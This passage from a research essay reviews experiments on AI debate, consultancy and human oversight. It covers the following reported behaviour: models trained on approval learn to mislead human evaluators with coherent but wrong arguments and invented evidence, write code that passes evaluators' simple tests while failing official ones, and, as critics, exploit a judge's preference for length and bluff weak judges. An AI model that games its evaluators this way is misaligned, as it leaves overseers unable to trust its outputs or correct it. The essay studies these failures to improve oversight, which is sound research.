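The AI's answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. But it is now more than three times as likely to be wrong as it was before the rejection, so a developer could use such rejections to decide which answers to check more closely.

### Accurate labels that teach the model nothing

If an AI is right 95% of the time and annotators approve everything, 95% of their approvals are correct. Almost any quality check would pass such labels, yet they are useless for correcting the AI. Training on approval can favour right answers only if annotators approve them more often than wrong ones. The difference between the two approval rates is

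*a* − (1 − *b*) = *a* + *b* − 1

For the judges of human consultants, this comes to 48 percentage points. For annotators who always defer, *a* is 100% and *b* is 0%, so the difference in reward between the model's right answers and its mistakes is zero, and the remaining 5% of errors stay. This is why Roger wanted judges to score each argument as if someone had assigned the answer at random.

The problem is worst when annotators rate one answer at a time. In the usual comparison task, both outputs come from the AI, so trusting it does not tell annotators which to prefer. They could still defer to the AI if they knew which output it favours.

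The threshold formula treats *a* and *b* as fixed, but both are likely to change as judges learn how reliable the AI is. Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, can be used to estimate roughly how much. In this model, the judge forms an overall impression of each answer and accepts the answer if the impression is above some cut-off. Impressions of right and wrong answers are assumed to follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with right answers making a better impression on average. An *a* of 88% and a *b* of 60% determine how far apart the curves are. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the judge maximizes accuracy by lowering the cut-off until *a* is about 99% and *b* only about 20%. Overall accuracy is then 91%, one percentage point better than deference.

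A perfectly rational judge would be right more often than one who always deferred to the AI, but would still miss four out of five of the AI's mistakes. The gap in approval rates between correct and incorrect answers, which training depends on, would shrink from 48 percentage points to about 19. Unlike this judge, real judges have automation bias and get bored.

Adding a second arguer may not stop the AI's reputation from influencing judges. Recchia and colleagues point out that a debate judge may know, or guess, which answer the AI would give if asked. A judge assessing whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may lean towards yes before hearing either side, because the model is right about so much else. They propose testing debate with judges who have already seen the AI's own answer. When they wrote, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using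 any oversight format had done better than judges who consulted a leading model that chose its own answers.

### Sending judges the likely errors

Michael's suggestion of concentrating supervision on likely errors would make the experiments with even odds more relevant, because it moves the share correct back towards half. How far it moves depends on the filter. Take 10,000 outputs, of which 9,500 are right and 500 wrong:

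| | Wrong outputs flagged | Right outputs flagged | Share correct among flagged outputs | Wrong outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good filter | 400 (80%) | 475 (5%) | 54% | 100 |
| Weaker filter | 200 (40%) | 950 (10%) | 83% | 300 |

With the good filter, judges with the same *a* and *b* as in the human consultancies would be right on about 75% of the flagged outputs, compared with 54% if they deferred to the AI. The weaker filter still flags wrong outputs four times as often as right ones, but the share of its flagged outputs that are correct is at the threshold, where judging is no more accurate than deferring.

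Whoever builds the filter won't know which outputs are wrong. An obvious approach is to flag outputs on which models disagree. A perfect version of this filter would select questions like Jiang and colleagues', on which one model was right and another wrong. But the filter would miss any mistake that all the models share, and annotators may be inclined to believe that mistake too. The flagged outputs would also tend to be hard ones, on which *a* and *b* could both be lower than in the experiments.

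Roger suggests a way to train the judge without having to find the AI's errors. Developers would choose similar questions with known answers, have the AI argue for a randomly chosen side, and train the judge to tell which arguments are for the right answer. The judge would practise on arguments that are for the right answer about half the time, then apply the same standard to the real outputs. No one has tested whether people could keep to that standard once they knew that the real outputs were mostly right.

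### How much a person can verify

People make mistakes in checking even when they are looking at the right outputs. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) calculate the effect of those mistakes. An interactive proof, an idea from theoretical computer science, lets a weak verifier test a claim by a much more powerful prover. The verifier picks small checks that the prover cannot predict, and each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but in this paper the verifier is a person who sometimes does.

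In the main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. With ten sessions, 100 requirements must hold, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser repeatedly picks a requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. If any check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly. A false claim then passes any one check with a probability of at most

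1 − *c* × (1 − *q*)

If the schedule has a single conflict, a random check finds it one time in 100, so *q* is 0.99. With *c* at 0.9, the bound is 0.991 per check. To keep the chance of accepting such a schedule to 5% or less, the organiser would need 332 passed checks in a row. The organiser has time for only 20, and a schedule with one conflict could pass all 20 with a probability of up to 83%.

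More checks alone would not solve this, because each one is another chance to reject a good schedule by mistake. If every slip led to a rejection, a perfect schedule would pass 20 checks only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) and would almost never pass 332. Checking all 100 requirements once would settle the matter if the organiser made no mistakes, but a person with limited time and attention can't guarantee that.

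Better checks make a large difference. A well-known random test for the product of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that a person with a calculating tool performs each test correctly about 99% of the time, and that the AI supplies what the person needs just as often. Five tests then keep the chance of accepting a wrong product below 4% and the chance of accepting a right one above 91%. With four tests, the upper limit for accepting a wrong product rises above 5%, and with six, the lower limit for accepting a right one falls below 90%. No people took part, so the reliability figures remain assumptions.

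Legal and surgical questions have no complete list of requirements to sample from. When Recchia and colleagues' judges searched for 20 minutes and found no contradiction, nobody knew how likely the search was to expose a wrong answer, so the judges couldn't know how much more confident to become. Half of them were also following research questions written by the AI they were checking, but the guarantee for the schedule holds only if the AI cannot influence which requirement is sampled.

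Zhang and colleagues also report simulations, without random checks, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. Sonnet initially got 47 answers wrong on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 7 of those cases (15%), Sonnet kept its wrong answer and Haiku accepted it. When the researchers gave Sonnet the right answer and told it to choose and defend a wrong one, Haiku accepted the wrong answer only 6% to 9% of the time. Seven acceptances are too few for a firm comparison, and Sonnet's own mistakes presumably fell on harder questions, though annotators would also encounter its mistakes on those questions.

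On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers unchanged and 25% of its right ones. On GPQA, which is hard but less so, it had accepted 67% of the right ones. Haiku was a useful checker on GPQA, but its approvals on Humanity's Last Exam carried no detectable information about whether an answer was correct.

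## Misleading arguments that emerge from training on approval

Nobody had trained Sonnet to get Haiku to accept its mistakes. But the models that annotators rate are trained on their approvals, which can make the models misleading even if nobody tells them to deceive.

A prompted liar has to work out in advance what will fool the judge. The consultant in the Pashkov session left out the invoice because anyone who had read the story could see how damaging it was. Training on approval can lead to misleading arguments without this foresight. The model produces many outputs, and the ones that win approval become more likely, including some that were wrong in a way the judge didn't notice.

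This can happen without any lying. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors, of which annotators accept 10%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they accept 70%. Overall they accept 40%. If training removes each kind in proportion to how often annotators reject it, 5 obvious errors and 35 subtle ones remain, and annotators now accept

(5 × 10% + 35 × 70%) / 40 = 62.5%

The annotators are still better off, since they accept 25 errors instead of 40. They would be worse off if training left the number of errors unchanged and made each one more convincing. We can't tell from a rising acceptance rate alone which of these has happened.

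### Picking the most persuasive draft

Khan and colleagues imitated this pressure without training the arguers. They used best-of-N selection, in which a second model picks the most persuasive of N drafts. Like the judge, the second model couldn't read the story, so it picked the draft that looked most convincing without it.

If one draft in ten happens to mislead in a way the judge won't catch, the chance that at least one of N drafts does so is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 10% for one draft, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen.

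With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, more drafts made consultants more persuasive. Those defending wrong answers improved relatively more, so judge accuracy fell. In debate, however, judges were more accurate when the arguers were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that consultants had more room to improve when defending wrong answers because their earlier training had already made them good at defending right ones and bad at defending wrong ones.

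Some of the decline in judge accuracy under consultancy may occur because the consultant already succeeds so often with right answers that it has little room to improve. Suppose extra drafts raise its success rate from 90% to 95% with right answers and from 20% to 30% with wrong ones. Judge accuracy then falls from 85% to 82.5%, even though the odds of success improve by a larger factor for right answers (from 9 to 19, against 0.25 to 0.43). This can't happen in debate, where any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

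The model judge in this experiment also accepted the consultant's answer unusually often, about 90% of the time according to Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. When the consultant is wrong half the time, such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, because even if it accepts every right answer, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones. People were right in 78% of their consultancies, so they can't have accepted the consultant's answer nearly as often, and the decline may not apply to them. The improvement in debate is also uncertain, because Kenton and colleagues found weaker results.

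### Training debaters and consultants

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used training instead of selecting among drafts. A small Llama 3 model debated copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't see. Training rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge was expected to be in the speaker's side at the end of the debate. The study also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent.

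The judge was again GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with consultants 72% of the time before any consultancy training. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it on human verdicts from the experiments by Michael's and Khan's groups, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

Debate training raised judge accuracy by four percentage points. Anthropic had trained debaters in 2023, using a trained judge, but Arnesen and colleagues report that this did not significantly increase accuracy. In consultancy, judges did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

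Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge two consultants' cases side by side, one for each answer, with neither consultant having seen the other's case. This closed most of the gap between consultancy and debate, which means that much of debate's advantage came from having both cases to compare, not from rebuttals. But accuracy in this format didn't rise with the consultants' skill either.

Because these arguers still had to defend assigned answers, training changed how they argued for a falsehood but couldn't change which falsehoods the judge heard.

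### People judging a model trained on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) let models choose their own answers and tested the results on people. For QuALITY questions, a small Llama 2 model picked one of two answers and argued for it. For programming problems, a small coding model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every official test.

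The researchers trained the QuALITY model separately with two reward models. One was trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' experiments, and the other on ordinary users' preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest official tests, to imitate the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

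Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes per QuALITY question, with the story in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
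|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, verdicts from Khan and colleagues' study | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

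The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The removal of errors on easy questions during training therefore can't explain the increases in this column, so the wrong outputs themselves must have become more convincing.

If half the answers are right, the difference between the approval rates for right and wrong answers is

1 − 2 × error rate

The difference falls from about 18 percentage points to about 4 in the second row, where the model was correct about half the time. After training, an evaluator's approval was almost no evidence of whether the answer was correct.

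Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the task, made more errors after the models were trained on approval, and they spent at least as much time on the trained models' outputs. Lazy or unusually gullible evaluators therefore don't explain the results. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

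### How the outputs changed

Before training, the QuALITY model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant. After training, they were more coherent and cited evidence that looked more authoritative, some of it invented. Training also made the programming model's code harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, and incorrect programs tended to pass them. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the untrained model's, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

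Nobody had told the models to do this, and some evidence suggests that it differs internally from planned deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had trained to write them when a hidden trigger appeared. On the model trained for approval, the detector did little better than chance. One possible explanation is that this model didn't represent its programs as wrong, so there was no concealment to detect. Whatever the reason, a safeguard that works on instructed or planted deception may fail on deception that training produces by accident.

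### How the evaluators' conditions differed

| | Human consultancies with assigned answers | Wen and colleagues' QuALITY test |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the answer | The experimenter | The model |
| Access to the story | Only what the consultant quoted | All of it, for three minutes |
| Quotes | Software verified them | The evaluator had to find them in the story |
| Questions to the arguer | Usually allowed | Not allowed |
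| Arguer | University debaters or a large prompted model | A small model, before and after training |
| Share correct | Half | About half |

The evaluators' conditions are closer to annotation, especially the short time limit and the model's freedom to choose its answer. Seeing the story helped them less than one might expect. An average passage had about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only a fifth of it in three minutes, so part of the passage was in effect hidden. They also had no software to catch invented quotes.

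In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, judges had 90 seconds with the story, saw no arguments, and were right 62% to 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had twice as long but were right only about 58% of the time, even before the model's training. The questions and people differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that seeing one argument for a possibly wrong answer can make judges less accurate than seeing none.

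The acceptance rates of 65% and 70% are well above the 40% for Michael and colleagues' human consultants. But they don't show that a small trained model is better at misleading people than a university debater, because the debaters' judges could ask questions and take as long as they liked. The rise from 41% to 65% is better evidence of the effect of training, because the evaluators worked under the same conditions before and after it.

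### A dispute about the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the QuALITY model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The software cut the stories so short during training that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

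Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the Chatbot Arena reward and reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model, and had it reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the exploitation disappeared.

The short stories weren't the only cause. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but rising reward no longer came with falling accuracy. The newer model or the different instructions must also have mattered, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

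Wen's group replied that they deliberately limited the evaluators' information, since real evaluators can't read everything either. This is reasonable to simulate, but the paper doesn't mention that the model couldn't read most of the story. A superhuman system would presumably know more than its raters, whereas this model often couldn't find the right answer and could improve its reward only by sounding better.

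The critique weakens the claim that standard training produces such a model, but it doesn't invalidate the measurements of how people judged one. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the first reward model. They also found milder problems in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of that result. The programming figures are therefore more trustworthy, though they come from only ten evaluators.

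### Adding a critic to the training

A critic might stop a model from exploiting its judge during training. Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) offer only indirect evidence for this, because they compared the verdicts a judge would give but didn't train anything on them. The critic helped mainly by reducing approvals of wrong answers, which the researchers consider especially valuable for training because rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

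*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) used best-of-N selection as a low-compute preview of training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 coding, proof and puzzle questions, and the researchers calculated the effect of selecting solutions by a weaker judge's scores. On the coding questions, stronger selection raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic, so selection doesn't always exploit the judge. Choosing the most effective critiques made no detectable difference, though 28 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

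Google DeepMind researchers did the full training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ratings. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used an answer key only to measure progress.

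In the single-player version, the solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In debate, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share. The solver chose its own answer, and the critic attacked that answer without having to defend another.

The single-player solver soon learned to exploit the judge by adding text that influenced the verdict without improving the mathematics. One type of addition appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

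With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse. Its peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the single player and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. This sounds more impressive than the two percentage points it represents. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so don't know when to stop.

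### Critics that exploit the judge

Debate worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit restored the balance but also left critics less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think debate training leads players to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

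They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who wants only a better solver might tolerate such objections, but they would be a serious problem for anyone relying on the judge's verdicts or the critic's explanations.

In another experiment, the DeepMind researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fifty words. The critic then often won by bluffing. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply.

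The solver exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions than in the ordinary single-player version, where it saw one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Human annotators also usually compare two outputs. They may not share this judge's weaknesses, but comparing outputs does not in itself prevent this kind of exploitation.

### When training overrides the instructions

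Prompted experiments assume that an arguer told to mislead will keep trying to mislead. The DeepMind researchers tested this by telling the solver to give wrong answers and then rewarding it for convincing the judge. At first it followed the instruction, and its accuracy was much lower. Later in training it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems correctly, presumably because that was an easier way to convince the judge.

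Instructing the critic to be honest also stopped working as training went on. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, and it nitpicked in the same way as a critic told to attack. When they told a critic to mislead the weakened judge, training did not stop its fabrications, because the judge kept accepting them.

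In all three cases, the behaviour that won approval lasted. An experiment with a model prompted to lie therefore measures how well a particular lie works, but it can't show whether a trained model would keep telling it. That depends on whether the truth wins more approval on the same question, as in Roger's analysis of open consultancy.

The results from trained models match those from prompted ones in two ways. A judge who hears only one side doesn't benefit from a more persuasive arguer, and an opponent helps. They also qualify two earlier findings. Rebuttals added almost nothing in most of the prompted experiments with model judges, but the solver's reply was valuable when training had taught the critic to bluff a weak judge. The unrestricted critic also became very good at winning without becoming more informative, so more skilful arguing doesn't always favour the truth in debate.

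### The missing experiment

Wen and colleagues' study is the only one of these in which people judged a trained model that chose its own answers. It comes close to Roger's proposed test of whether a consultant trained to convince starts defending answers it believes are wrong. But the researchers didn't measure what their model believed, and the model didn't have most of the story, so it often can't have known the answer. The study also had no debate condition. Later training studies added opponents but replaced the people with model judges, and no 2026 study appears to have combined trained arguers, human judges and a free choice of answer.

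People might resist the tricks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, such as length, and fall for others that tests with model judges would not reveal. To find out, researchers could repair the training, save copies of the model at several stages, and have people judge each copy's answers with and without a trained critic. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong answers that people accept, they would need nearly 400 judgments of wrong answers at each stage they compared. If half the answers were right, they would need about 800 judgments per stage, close to the 953 that Khan and colleagues collected in their whole main test.
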